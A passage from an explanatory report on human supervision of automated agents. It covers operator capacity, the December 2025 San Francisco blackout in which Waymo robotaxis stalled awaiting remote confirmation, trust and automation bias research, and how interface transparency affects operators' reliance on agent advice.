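If each interaction also involves two minutes of waiting (again an invented figure), fan-out drops from 10 to 9/3 + 1 = 4. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008), Cummings and Mitchell identified three reasons a drone waits. The operator may need time to reorient to its situation, be busy with another drone, or not have noticed that it needs help. In their simulation of one person supervising several drones, counting these waits cut the predicted capacity by up to 67%, mainly because operators lost track of the situation. Capacity fell by 36% even under management by exception, where the drones need fewer answers from the operator.

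Waiting time grows with the number of agents, so the value a planner puts into the formula has to come from a trial with about as many agents as the operator will have.

### From 16 missiles to 100 robots

In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007), Cummings and Guerlain measured how many missiles one operator could supervise. In a simulator, 42 US Navy personnel each redirected 8, 12 or 16 missiles in flight to new targets while doing other tasks. With 16 missiles, their performance and situation awareness were significantly worse. The researchers suggest that performance starts to suffer when operators are busy more than about 70% of the time. That percentage is more useful to a city than the number of missiles, although a traffic centre would need to check it with its own staff.

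One operator can manage many more agents by directing them in groups. *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, by Adams, Hamell and Walker, describes field exercises in which one commander directed a swarm of more than 100 ground and aerial robots. The commander called prepared plays, much like the ambulance corridor on Canal Street, and the robots worked out their own movements. The commander's estimated workload often exceeded the overload threshold, but only for a few minutes at a time.

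The two studies are compatible, because the missile operators made a separate decision for each missile and the swarm commander did not. An operator's limit seems to depend less on the number of machines than on the number of separate decisions they require. On Interstate 24, software posts the speed limits on 67 signs, and the staff make almost no separate decisions.

City air taxis may eventually pose the same problem. Yamac Sagirli, Zhao and Wang (2024), in *Human-Computer Interaction and Human-AI Collaboration in Advanced Air Mobility*, outline what a person supervising several aircraft would need, including a clear view of the whole fleet and tools to step in quickly in an emergency. They do not specify how many aircraft one operator could supervise.

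### Why an average is not enough

The fan-out formula assumes that agents need help at different times. If each agent on Canal Street normally needed one minute of attention every half hour (an invented rate), one operator could handle 31 agents by this formula. But at 17:11 three are almost too many, because one burst main caused all three requests and each answer depends on the others.

Robotaxis show the same effect on a larger scale. Aurora (2026), Waymo and other companies described their remote staff in letters to Senator Edward Markey. At Waymo, an available assistant with the right certification takes the next request, spends seconds on it and returns to a shared pool. According to Waymo's letter, the driving software resolves the vast majority of its requests before an assistant answers. Waymo keeps its ratio of staff to vehicles confidential, but its public figures for February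 2026 are about 70 assistants on duty for 3,000 vehicles, or roughly 43 vehicles per assistant.

The request rates in this example are invented. If a request takes 30 seconds, one assistant can answer 120 an hour, and 70 assistants can answer 8,400. If each of the 3,000 cars sends a request every two hours, the total is 1,500 requests an hour, or about 18% of this capacity. By the fan-out formula, one assistant could then serve 241 cars, more than five times the actual ratio of about 43 cars per assistant.

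If a power cut makes 1,000 of the cars each request help every five minutes, those cars alone send 12,000 requests an hour, enough to make the queue grow by 60 a minute. Fan-out falls to 5/0.5 + 1 = 11, so the 70 assistants could keep up with only 770 cars.

The queue eventually stops growing because a car that is already waiting does not send another request. The assistants answer 140 requests a minute, so 1,000 cars would each get an answer about every 7.1 minutes. If each car drives for five minutes after an answer, it then waits about 2.1 minutes for the next one, and about 300 cars are stopped at any moment. On a real street the result could be worse, since a stopped car can block others that then need help too.

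Cars can also wait a long time when many requests arrive at once, even if the hourly total is within capacity. If 1,000 of the 1,500 requests in an ordinary hour arrived in the same minute, the last car would wait about seven minutes, although the assistants would have little to do for most of that hour.

### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic signals went dark. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but a car sometimes requests confirmation from a remote assistant and waits for the answer before going. Three days later, in *Autonomously navigating the real world*, Waymo explained that it had introduced these checks out of caution when its service was new, and said that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that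 Saturday.

The following timeline combines the city's account, Waymo's filing to the state regulator, and the mayor's text messages. The city's account is in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed with the same regulator for itself and the police, fire and emergency departments. The text messages appear in Mass Transit's *CA: Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis* (2026).

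| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About noon | The first signals fail. Waymo's cars cross them without notable trouble, by the company's account. |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation, where a Waymo car is blocking traffic. They move it to make room for other crews. |
| About 3:00 p.m. | Waymo begins recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power. |
| About 5:00 p.m. | Confirmation requests rise far above their usual level, and answers slow down. |
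| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out for Natoma and 7th Streets. A disabled Waymo car stops it on the way. |
| 5:28 p.m. | City staff call Waymo's hotline for first responders and ask the company to move the car. |
| 5:32 p.m. | Firefighters set out for a fire near Grant Avenue, and the city tells robotaxi companies to avoid the area. A Waymo car blocks one of the fire crews. |
| 5:46 p.m. | Mayor Daniel Lurie texts Waymo's co-chief executive about the blocked fire engine. |
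| 5:53 p.m. | A dispatcher calling about the car on Grant Avenue is still on hold. |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service. City staff call again to ask when a crew will reach the car blocking the ambulance. |
| 8:24 p.m. | The co-chief executive tells the mayor that all the locations he reported are clear. |

The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. SFMTA does not report what happened to the patient.

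Suspending the service did not clear the streets at once, and the city received most of its reports about robotaxis afterward, between 6 and 8 p.m. It counted 42 incidents that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and believes staff left many others unrecorded because they had more urgent work. In seven of the 42, Waymo cars blocked city buses or trams, one of which was delayed by 41 minutes.

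Dispatchers and passengers also had to wait for Waymo's staff. Dispatchers called the company's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold, with one call lasting 53 minutes. A passenger in a stalled car told Fortune (2025) that he tried to reach customer support for about three minutes before giving up and getting out. The power cut had overloaded the staff who answered the cars, the city and the passengers, so no group of staff could easily take on another's work.

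### Vehicles, stops and retrievals

The figure of roughly 1,600 reported for the blackout counts stops, and some cars stopped more than once. In the filing from which the figure comes, Waymo (2026) reported 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not proceed without outside help, but only 829 of its vehicles drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood also described the 1,593 as stoppages when he opened a city hearing on 2 March 2026, according to The Voice of San Francisco. However, the county transportation authority, SFCTA, wrote in its summary of the hearing that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled.

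Waymo had at first refused to give the number, calling it a trade secret, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). When it released the figure, it said that not all the stops happened at dark signals and that some came from ordinary congestion. It also acknowledged that it could not always tell whether a car had needed the help it received.

More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. In the others, about 63 or 64, someone had to retrieve the car, although a few of these cars were parked out of the way. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency crews had moved, while the city recorded at least four. Neither source gives the total time that cars stood in traffic. At two minutes each, 1,593 stops would total 53 hours, which is a minimum.

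Waymo blames the delays on a surge of confirmation requests. This is probably right, but a shortage of assistants may not be the whole explanation. If all 7,000 crossings had needed a confirmation and half had taken place in a single hour, the 3,500 requests would have been 42% of what 70 assistants could answer in that hour at a hypothetical 30 seconds each. Either answers took much longer than that, or far fewer assistants were available for this kind of request, or the cars sent many requests besides those that led to a crossing.

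Poor handling of the queue is another possibility. Soon after the blackout, Bryant Walker Smith suggested in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that weak systems for sorting and assigning requests could cause delays that lead to further delays. He noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so assistants might have to free particular cars first. Smith called this speculation, and confirming it would require Waymo's request logs. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune that the blackout looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure.

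Overload at 5 p.m. also cannot explain the car that was blocking traffic outside the substation at 2:20.

### Five remedies and their costs

Waymo now gives its cars information about regional power cuts so that they need fewer confirmations to cross junctions where the traffic lights are out. In the invented example, halving the requests from 12,000 to 6,000 an hour would reduce the assistants' workload to 71% of capacity, close to the limit Cummings and Guerlain suggest. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, argued in Mass Transit that the cars could have avoided the jams if they had been allowed to proceed without the extra check.

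When a car does not wait for a person to confirm its decision, nobody can catch a mistake before it enters the junction. A needless wait delays traffic, but a wrong decision to go could injure someone. The 7,000 crossings do not show how large this risk is, because Waymo has not said how many of them a person had confirmed. Confirmation can also fail, as it did when a person gave the wrong answer about the Austin school bus.

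At the March hearing, Waymo's Chinmay Jain said that the company can now send one instruction to its whole fleet during a regional outage, so that cars at dark signals need not contact an assistant (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). His reported explanation did not include results from a later outage. Waymo has also set up an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, which should help staff notice sooner that an instruction is needed.

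Sending one instruction to all the affected cars would save far more work than answering each car faster, for the same reason that one commander could direct 100 robots. However, a mistake in the instruction would affect every car that received it. During the blackout, an instruction to treat signals as four-way stops would have been wrong at some junctions, where police were directing traffic by hand. Someone also has to draw the boundary of the affected area and redraw it as the power returns street by street.

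Assistants can triage requests, answering the most urgent first. According to SFCTA, Waymo told the hearing that it had created such a system. If ten of the 300 stopped cars in the example were blocking emergency vehicles, answering those ten first would delay the others by only about four seconds.

Triage adds no capacity, though, and it depends on knowing which cars are urgent. A car may be unable to detect that an ambulance is stuck three vehicles behind it. City dispatchers had this information but were on hold, so the hotline would have to feed directly into the assistants' queue. Waymo would also need to limit how long low-priority cars could wait.

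Answering 12,000 requests an hour would take 100 assistants working without pause, or 143 if each was busy 70% of the time. The second figure is twice the number Waymo has on duty. Mahmood called on the company to expand its staff and prepare a much larger workforce for emergencies. Cummings told Cyprus Mail that the federal government should require backup remote staff for catastrophic failures.

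A company would have to pay reserve staff through many quiet weeks, or call them in when needed and accept a delay. They would also need practice. Waymo tests its assistants on each type of request and recertifies them every six months, so it could not quickly bring in untrained staff. Its shared pool already provides some reserve against a local emergency, because assistants can switch from quiet cities to the busy one. A software fault that stopped cars in every city would use up that reserve immediately.

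Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Senator Markey that it watches how busy its remote staff are and can add staff, move work to another centre or make fewer robotaxis available. Removing cars early might have helped in San Francisco, where Koopman thinks Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began having trouble. Waymo kept going partly so that passengers could finish their trips, and an earlier suspension would have left more people looking for transport in a city without power. A sensible compromise would be to stop accepting new trips while finishing those under way.

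Aurora requires its driverless trucks to remain safe if no remote assistant replies, for example by pulling off the freeway. Waymo's cars can find a place to stop if they lose their connection, but in December some waited at junctions for delayed answers. Smith argues that what a car does while it waits should affect how regulators classify it. If it pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not, he would arguably rate it at level 3 on the industry's scale of driving automation rather than level 4. Level 3, unlike level 4, relies on a person as a fallback.

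Pulling over is harder in a city than on a freeway. A car that cannot determine whether to cross a dark junction may have to cross it to reach a free space. Hundreds of cars looking for kerb space could block bus stops and fire hydrants, and staff might later have to collect many of them. Letting each car wait up to a time limit before it pulls over, with the limit set as in the waiting rule, would reduce the number that pull over needlessly.

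Even with these drawbacks, a safe fallback should probably come first. An earthquake could knock out both the mobile network and the power, leaving no assistant able to answer a car, sort its request or send it new instructions. Only a car that can cross or pull over by itself would still get out of the way. SFMTA wants the state to require companies to write emergency plans that match the size of their fleets and test those plans in exercises with city agencies. Such an exercise could include disconnecting the cars from their remote staff and counting how many still block the road after two minutes.

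## Trust, overreliance and underreliance

During the San Francisco blackout, Waymo's cautious checks at dark signals probably left many cars stopped in the road. Checking too little is also risky because nobody catches the agent's mistakes. Many times a shift, an operator must decide how much to check an agent's advice, usually without knowing whether the advice is right.

### Trust, reliance and reliability

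Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is what the operator does, such as following the agent's output or leaving the agent in charge. Reliability is how often the agent is right.

Trust and reliance often differ. An operator on Canal Street may trust the signal-control agent but set the junctions by hand because configuring the agent would take too long. Another may distrust the agent but leave it running because they have to answer the phone. In Lee and See's model, beliefs about an agent shape trust, which combines with workload, self-confidence and perceived risk to form an intention to rely on the agent or not. Time pressure or a configuration error can still prevent the operator from acting on that intention. A city therefore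 cannot determine how much its operators rely on an agent from a trust questionnaire, or why they rely on it from a log of accepted recommendations.

Overreliance means following an agent when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. Lee and See give examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for hours and ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers, so the mills lost much of their benefit.

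### Calibrated trust

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the agent can do. Lee and See call it overtrust when trust exceeds the agent's ability and distrust when it falls short.

A match on average isn't enough. Suppose, with invented figures, that a signal agent recommends a good plan 95% of the time in ordinary traffic but only 50% of the time when a lane floods. An operator who always treats it as 90% reliable is close to right over a year and badly wrong on the day the water main bursts. Lee and See therefore add two further properties:

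- **Resolution** is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of ability. With poor resolution, a large drop in the agent's ability causes only a small drop in trust.
- **Specificity** is how closely trust follows a particular function or moment. An operator might trust an agent to predict queues but not to choose a plan, or trust it on most evenings but not this one.

Operators can base their trust on an agent's past performance, on how it works, or on what its designers built it to do. A new agent has no local record, so trust in it may rest mainly on its stated purpose. The bus-priority agent is meant to help buses, which is a good reason to trust its bus data and to be more careful with its estimate of everyone else's delay. Lee and See report that trust with several bases tends to be sturdier than trust based on performance alone.

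### Complacency and automation bias

In this field, complacency means checking an agent too little, as when an operator stops looking at the cameras because the incident-detection agent has raised no alerts all evening. Automation bias means letting an agent's advice replace one's own search for evidence. For example, an operator might approve a recommendation to close a lane without opening the camera that would show the lane is clear.

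Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, distinguished complacency from automation bias by looking at the first failure after a run of correct advice. If the agent gives no advice when it should, anyone who misses the problem has probably been complacent. If it gives wrong advice and the person follows it, automation bias is the more likely cause.

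In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey traced both complacency and bias to attention. They argued that complacency arises when a person has several tasks and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. They concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not eliminate it.

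The experiments behind this account are fairly consistent. Lee and See describe one in which people who had other tasks often missed failures of highly reliable automation, and another in which people with nothing else to do caught almost all of them. The researchers found the same pattern when they repeated the work with experienced pilots and with rare faults, which addressed concerns about inexperienced participants and unrealistically frequent failures. A city operator who watches cameras, answers police calls and types up incidents is much more like the people in the first group.

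In a related experiment, participants took over one automated monitoring task for ten minutes during a simulated flight. Afterwards, they detected substantially more automation failures than those whose task stayed automated throughout. The short periods of manual control that Bainbridge recommended may therefore also keep operators attentive.

Not everyone accepts "complacency" as an explanation. Alberdi (2009) argues that the errors often come from more complex ways of deciding under uncertainty, and depend on the particular case, the operator's skill and the computer's design. Neville Moray, whose experiments with Lee underlie much of the research on trust, also pointed out that checking takes attention away from other tasks. An operator who continuously watched an agent that fails once a year would neglect everything else, so even someone who divides attention perfectly will miss some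 failures. An investigator who finds that an operator was not looking at the right screen should therefore ask how often that screen was worth checking before deciding that the operator was careless.

In *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators*, written for the French transmission company RTE, Marot, Rozier and colleagues (2020) warn that persuasive recommendations could lead control-room staff to rely too heavily on an assistant and gradually lose their expertise. The assistant was still at the design stage. Mussi and colleagues describe a hypothetical operator who trusts the AI too much during an emergency, neglects a manual step to relieve a congested line, and so allows a widespread outage. Both scenarios are plausible, but neither helps to estimate how often such failures would occur.

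### Measuring reliance with 100 alerts

To measure reliance properly, a city needs four facts about each decision: what the operator thought at first, what the AI advised, what the operator finally decided, and which answer was correct. Max Schemmer and colleagues built a measure from these in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023). It consists of two rates:

- **Relative AI reliance:** of the cases in which the operator was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share in which the operator switched to the AI's answer.
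- **Relative self-reliance:** of the cases in which the operator was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share in which the operator held firm.

In an invented case, an incident-detection agent and two operators, A and B, each judge whether the same 100 alerts are real. The operators make the same first judgements and differ only in how they respond to the agent.

| Who is right at first | Alerts | Operator A, finally correct | Operator B, finally correct |
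|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Only the AI | 20 | 16 | 16 |
| Only the operator | 10 | 4 | 7 |
| Neither | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **100** | **80** | **83** |

Working alone, either operator would get 70 cases right and the AI would get 80. Operator A accepts the AI's correct advice in 16 of the 20 cases where only the AI is right, a relative AI reliance of 80%. A keeps the correct answer in 4 of the 10 cases where only the operator is right, a relative self-reliance of 40%. A therefore gets 80 right, no more than the AI alone. Operator B keeps the correct answer in three more of those 10 cases and gets 83.

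If *a* is relative AI reliance and *s* is relative self-reliance, the final score is 60 + 20*a* + 10*s*. This beats the AI's 80 only if *s* > 2(1 − *a*). Operators who accept 80% of the AI's useful corrections must keep their own correct judgment in more than 40% of the cases where the AI's advice would mislead them. Operators who accept half of the corrections or fewer cannot beat the AI, even if they reject every piece of bad advice. The highest possible score is 90, because the operator and the AI are both wrong about the other ten alerts and neither prompts the other to reconsider.

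The operator and the AI disagree about 30 alerts, and the AI is right about 20 of them. An operator who cannot tell good advice from bad should therefore always follow the AI, which gives 80 correct answers. Following it in a random two-thirds of disagreements, to match how often it is right, would give about 77. The operator can get more than 80 right only with extra knowledge, such as a phone call from the water company or the memory that one camera always misreads wet tarmac.

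An acceptance rate alone doesn't show how often operators are right to follow the AI. Operator A follows it in 22 of the 30 disagreements, 16 times rightly and 6 times wrongly. Another operator could also follow it 22 times, but 19 times rightly and 3 times wrongly, and finish with 86. A manager who looked only at acceptance rates would see no difference between them.

The measure is harder to use in a live control room than in a laboratory. Operators would have to record a judgement before seeing the advice, which takes time and may make them more attached to their first answer. A city could do this for a sample of alerts or in a simulator. It would also need far more than 100 alerts, since only ten here test whether operators keep to their own judgement, and the gap between 4 and 7 could easily be chance. The measure also counts every error equally, although a missed crash usually matters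 more than an unnecessary camera check.

### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

An air traffic controller can often choose among several safe ways to keep two aircraft from passing too close to each other, such as turning one or changing the other's altitude. Hilburn, Westin and Borst (2014) asked in *Will Controllers Accept a Machine That Thinks Like They Think?* whether controllers accept a computer's advice more readily if it matches their own way of solving the problem, a match the researchers call strategic conformance.

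One study tested whether controllers respond better to computer advice that matches their own solutions. The researchers recorded a controller's solution to a conflict and later presented either that solution or a different one as the computer's advice, so they didn't have to build an AI to imitate each controller. Matching advice improved both acceptance and performance, but controllers sometimes rejected their own earlier solutions, believing a computer had produced them.

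Westin, Borst and Hilburn, in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, followed this up with 14 controllers in real-time simulations. They examined three possible reasons for the rejections:

- **Inconsistency.** Controllers may not solve the same conflict the same way twice, so an old solution may no longer appeal to them.
- **Source bias.** They may judge advice more harshly if they think it comes from a machine.
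- **Interface representation.** They may fail to recognise a good solution because of how the screen presents it.

The distinction matters because only source bias is clearly a form of unjustified distrust. A controller who resolved a conflict last month by turning an aircraft may have good reason to change its altitude instead today. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers need to know how often controllers change their minds without any advice. For illustration, suppose controllers reject their own disguised solutions 25% of the time, but also choose a different solution 20% of the time when they solve the same conflict again without advice. Inconsistency could then account for most of the rejections.

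An older experiment described in Lee and See's review suggests that there may be some source bias. Participants were more confident in themselves than in an automated aid, even though the aid's performance was based on their own behaviour and exactly matched theirs.

These studies are useful to a city because they tested professionals on a simulated version of their own job. However, fourteen people is a small sample for separating three explanations, and a conflict between two aircraft is a simpler problem than a flooded junction with three agents. The method would therefore transfer to a city more easily than the results. For example, a traffic centre could mix its engineers' own past timing plans with an agent's recommendations and see which ones the engineers reject.

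Conformance also gives an agent fewer chances to correct the operator, because it can do so only where the two disagree. Acceptance rates don't measure this loss. If the agent in the 100-alert example copied the operator's judgement every time, the operator would presumably accept all its advice and get 70 right, ten fewer than the original agent would get alone. An agent could still match the operator's habits when several plans are equally good, and depart from them when it has evidence that another plan is better.

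### False alarms and silence

An alarm signals that the operator should act, while silence implies that no action is needed. Lee and See describe experiments by Joachim Meyer in which people treated these two signals differently and were more cautious about acting on a warning. The same agent can deserve very different levels of trust when it raises an alarm and when it stays silent.

Suppose an incident-detection agent reviews 1,000 short video clips during a shift, and ten show a real incident (all figures are invented). It catches nine of the ten and raises a false alarm on 30 of the other 990. The operator then receives 39 alarms, of which 23% are real. It raises no alarm on the remaining 961 clips, and 960 of those (99.9%) contain no incident.

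An operator with well-calibrated trust would therefore doubt each alarm without ignoring them all. If each camera check takes 30 seconds, checking all 39 alarms takes about 20 minutes of the shift and finds nine incidents. This would be worthwhile on most shifts, though perhaps not during the busiest 15 minutes, when the checks would delay calls to the police.

Cities can raise operators' response rate by making alarms seem more urgent, even if the alarms are no more accurate. Lee and See cite an experiment in which more urgent warnings got more responses despite a high rate of false alarms. A supplier could use this to make its agent seem more successful while taking operators' attention from other work. Fewer false alarms at the same detection rate would be better evidence of improvement.

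### Trust after an error

Trust takes time to adjust after a fault. In laboratory experiments by Lee and Moray, trust fell after a temporary fault and recovered gradually once the automation worked again. With a lasting fault, it kept falling until people understood the problem and learned to work around it. Lee and Moray's equation for how trust changes over time explained between 60% and 86% of the variation in people's reliance on the automation.

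A simplified version of such an equation shows why the delay matters. Let *T*₀ be the operator's trust at the start and *C* the agent's ability, both on a scale from 0 to 100. If trust moves towards ability at a rate proportional to the gap between them, then after time *t*:

*T*(*t*) = *C* + (*T*₀ − *C*)e^(−*t*/*τ*)

Here *τ* is the time in which the gap shrinks to about 37% of its original size. Suppose that *τ* is two hours and that trust and ability both start at 90 (invented values). A sensor fails, and the agent's ability drops to 60. Two hours later the operator's trust has fallen only to 71, an overtrust of 11 points. A technician then repairs the sensor and ability returns to 90, which turns the overtrust into a distrust of 19 points. After two more hours, trust has risen to 83.

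In practice, trust is likely to recover more slowly than this symmetrical equation implies. Lee and See report that an automated system's worst behaviour has a disproportionate effect on trust, and that early unreliability keeps trust low even after the system improves. An operator who switches the agent off also stops seeing how well it performs. This is less of a problem if the agent only displays information, because the operator can keep comparing that information with the camera footage. If the agent sets the signals, operators can see that it has improved only if someone lets it run. Cities would therefore be wise not to launch an unreliable early version on the assumption that staff will trust it once it improves.

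Experiments found that a small fault with unpredictable effects could damage trust more than a large but constant one. If an agent's predicted arrival time for a bus is always four minutes too early, the operator can add four minutes. An agent whose predictions may be up to two minutes early or late is harder to use, although its errors are smaller. Telling operators about a known fault also helps, because people will use faulty automation if they know in advance what is wrong with it.

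The level of reliability below which people stop trusting an agent depends on the system and the setting. Estimates in the studies that Lee and See reviewed range from 60% to 90%.

### Experience and workload

Experience with automation can make people rely on it more, while experience with the job can make them rely on it less. In one experiment, pilots, who were used to automation, trusted and relied on it more than students did, while the students were more confident in themselves. In a study of a vehicle navigation aid, the aid's errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a city they knew well, where they were more confident of finding their own way. An operator who has worked the same junctions for 20 years might give up on a new signal agent after a few mistakes that a newcomer would tolerate.

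Marot and colleagues describe a different risk for experts. Experience lets grid operators make good decisions quickly and with little conscious effort, but it can also make them overconfident and likely to overlook unusual information. Less experienced operators reason more slowly and may concentrate so hard on one problem that they miss new information. An assistant might help both groups by interrupting with an unexpected fact, but a confident recommendation might discourage them from looking further.

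High workload can increase or reduce reliance on an agent. An operator with many tasks has less time to check an agent that is already running, which favours overreliance. But if the agent has to be set up first, a busy operator has a reason to leave it off. Overreliance may be a particular risk during the evening peak in Virginia's traffic centres, because the operators on shift are often new and have the least local knowledge with which to question an agent. This is an inference from the laboratory findings. A centre could check it by comparing how operators handle deliberately faulty advice on quiet and busy shifts.

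Training can help if it covers when an agent fails as well as how to use it. Lee and See cite work in which air traffic controllers developed more appropriate trust after learning how the reliability of their decision aids varied with the situation. Training on the Canal Street signal agent could cover situations such as a flooded lane, a closed junction and a police officer directing traffic.

### When trust spreads from one agent to another

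An operator working with several agents could judge each one separately (component-specific trust) or treat them as a single system (system-wide trust). In the laboratory experiments that Lee and See reviewed, a fault in one automatic controller did not lower people's trust in similar controllers that worked independently of it. If city operators behave the same way, an error by the bus-priority agent need not lead them to reject the ambulance-routing agent.

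However, city agents are often not independent. If all three agents on Canal Street use a road map that is several years out of date, one agent's mistake about a closed turning is a good reason to doubt the others. An operator's trust in one agent should carry over to another to the extent that the two share sensors, maps, models or suppliers. Operators can only judge this if somebody tells them what the agents share, which is difficult when separate organisations bought the agents.

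Agreement between agents is weaker evidence when they share data. Suppose two agents each judge whether a road is blocked, each is right 80% of the time, and blocked and clear roads are equally common (invented figures). If their errors are independent, both are right in 64% of cases and both are wrong in 4%, so when they agree, they are right 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or about 94%, of the time. If both repeat one camera's reading, they always agree but are right only 80% of the time. An operator who treats that agreement as independent confirmation will trust it too much.

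Lee and See note that gossip can shape people's trust in a system before they have used it, so one bad night with an agent may affect how much operators who were not on shift trust it. Operators also need to judge whether their colleagues trust the agent appropriately, which Lee and See call meta trust. At a shift change, "the signal agent has been fine all evening" could mean that the last operator checked its plans or that nobody looked. When Lee and See wrote, researchers had not yet studied how trust develops in groups that share responsibility for automation. A handover note that listed the agent's known faults and the plans staff had overridden would be more useful to the next operator than a general impression.

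### Whether more trust is better

Suppliers and managers often want operators to trust an agent more. Whether this helps depends on how well the operator already distinguishes good advice from bad. In the 100-alert example, an operator who never followed the agent would get 70 alerts right, and one who always followed it would get 80. Operator B already gets 83 right, and would get three fewer by always following the agent.

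How much operators should rely on the agent also depends on conditions. Suppose that during a flood, of 100 alerts, the agent alone is right about 5, the operator alone is right about 25, both are right about 60 and both are wrong about 10 (these figures are again invented). Always following the agent now gives 65 correct decisions, and never following it gives 85. A campaign to raise trust that worked well in ordinary traffic would do considerable harm here. Lee and See recommend designing for appropriate trust rather than greater trust. They also suggest that a simpler agent may sometimes be better than a more capable one, if operators can understand when it will fail.

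Operators can reasonably be asked to defer more often when an agent is much more accurate than they are and they have no time to check. Lee and See themselves would give automation the final authority over some time-critical decisions. In those cases, a city should decide openly that the agent is in charge and test it accordingly. If the city instead kept an approval button that staff have learned always to press, the operator would become what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for failures they had little control over.

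People who are inclined to trust automation do not necessarily monitor it poorly. In one experiment, people who scored high on a questionnaire meant to detect complacency noticed 53.4% of automation failures, compared with 18.7% among those who scored low. This is a single surprising result, but it is a good reason not to select control-room staff because they distrust technology.

### Whether distrust is a safe default

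Distrusting the agent keeps the operator in charge, but it is safe only if rejecting the agent's advice has a safe result. Rejecting every plan for Canal Street could leave the ambulance in a queue, and rejecting a warning about an overloaded power line could be worse.

An operator who distrusts all three agents on Canal Street and checks every figure could also take longer than the three minutes available. The most useful check is the one that could change the decision, which here is whether the plan needs both lanes at the third junction.

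Low reliance on an agent can also persist for bad reasons. Operators who do not use the agent see little of what it can do, so they have no grounds for trusting it more and continue not to use it. Lee and See suggest that this feedback can magnify small initial differences between operators. One operator might try the agent, find that it works and come to use it constantly, while a similar operator never tries it.

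A city could break this cycle by running a new agent alongside its operators before anyone depends on it. For several weeks, the agent would record what it would have done, while the operators made their own decisions without seeing its advice. Comparing the two would show staff where the agent does better and where the operators do. This is fairly straightforward for incident alerts, because somebody can later establish what happened. For signal plans, the comparison would depend partly on predicting how the plan that did not run would have performed, so operators would still have to try the agent on real streets, starting with junctions where mistakes do little harm.

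## How the interface changes what operators do

An operator can check an agent's advice only against the information on the screen, the phone and the camera feeds, and only in the time available. Changing the screen can therefore change how often the operator follows bad advice, even if the agent stays the same. Most experiments on this used students or online volunteers, though a few used pilots or grid operators.

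### Goals, reasons and predicted results

Transparency is the extent to which an interface shows an agent's goals, reasons, uncertainty and expected results. In 2014 Jessie Chen, a US Army researcher, and her colleagues sorted this information into three levels, which match the three parts of situation awareness: noticing, understanding and predicting. The Canal Street messages below are invented.

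- **Level 1** covers the agent's current state, goal and proposed action: "Hold eastbound green for the ambulance from 17:14."
- **Level 2** covers its reasons and the constraints it considered: "Otherwise the queue at junction two will block the ambulance."
- **Level 3** covers predicted results and their uncertainty: "Ambulance delay 1.5 minutes, longer if junction three loses a lane."

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado et al., 2016) tested these levels with college students who directed several unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended a first and a second plan. Every student completed eight missions at each of three transparency levels. In three of the eight, outside information, such as an intelligence report, made the agent's first choice wrong. The operator on Canal Street faces a similar problem after the water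 company's call.

*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) reviewed this experiment and four others for Australia's defence science agency. The table uses its percentages. The first row comes from subtracting the reported gains, and the last column combines the two rates, weighting them by the five correct and three wrong recommendations.

| The screen showed | Accepted correct advice | Rejected wrong advice | Right decisions out of 8 |
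|---|---|---|---|
| The plan only | 76% | 55% | 5.5 |
| The plan and reasons | 87% | 67% | 6.4 |
| The plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 6.9 |

A student who always accepted the first plan would have got five right. Showing reasons helped students with both right and wrong advice, while showing uncertainty mainly helped them reject wrong advice. Neither addition increased workload or response time.

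Showing uncertainty raised the share of right decisions by about 6.5 percentage points in the experiment, where the agent was wrong three times in eight. The gain would probably be smaller in a city, where a usable agent should be wrong much less often. With an agent that is right 95% of the time (an invented figure), the same two rates would give a gain of 2.6 points. Operators might also stop reading the uncertainty notes if the notes rarely mattered.

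A later version of the experiment separated uncertainty from other predictions. According to *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a review of three research programmes that used Chen's model, performance was again best with the most information, but this time people took significantly longer to respond. Stowers and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency*, also found that participants seemed to rate an interface as less usable when it showed uncertainty, although they performed better with it. A city that chose its interfaces by staff preference might therefore reject the one that operators perform better with.

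An extra detail can also undo the benefit of an explanation. In experiments with the RoboLeader agent, participants guided a convoy through a simulated town while doing other tasks, and the agent sometimes recommended a new route. When it gave a reason, such as dense fog, participants accepted fewer wrong recommendations. When it also said how old the information was, for example one hour, they did about as badly as with no reason. The age was hard to interpret because after an hour the fog might have cleared or thickened.

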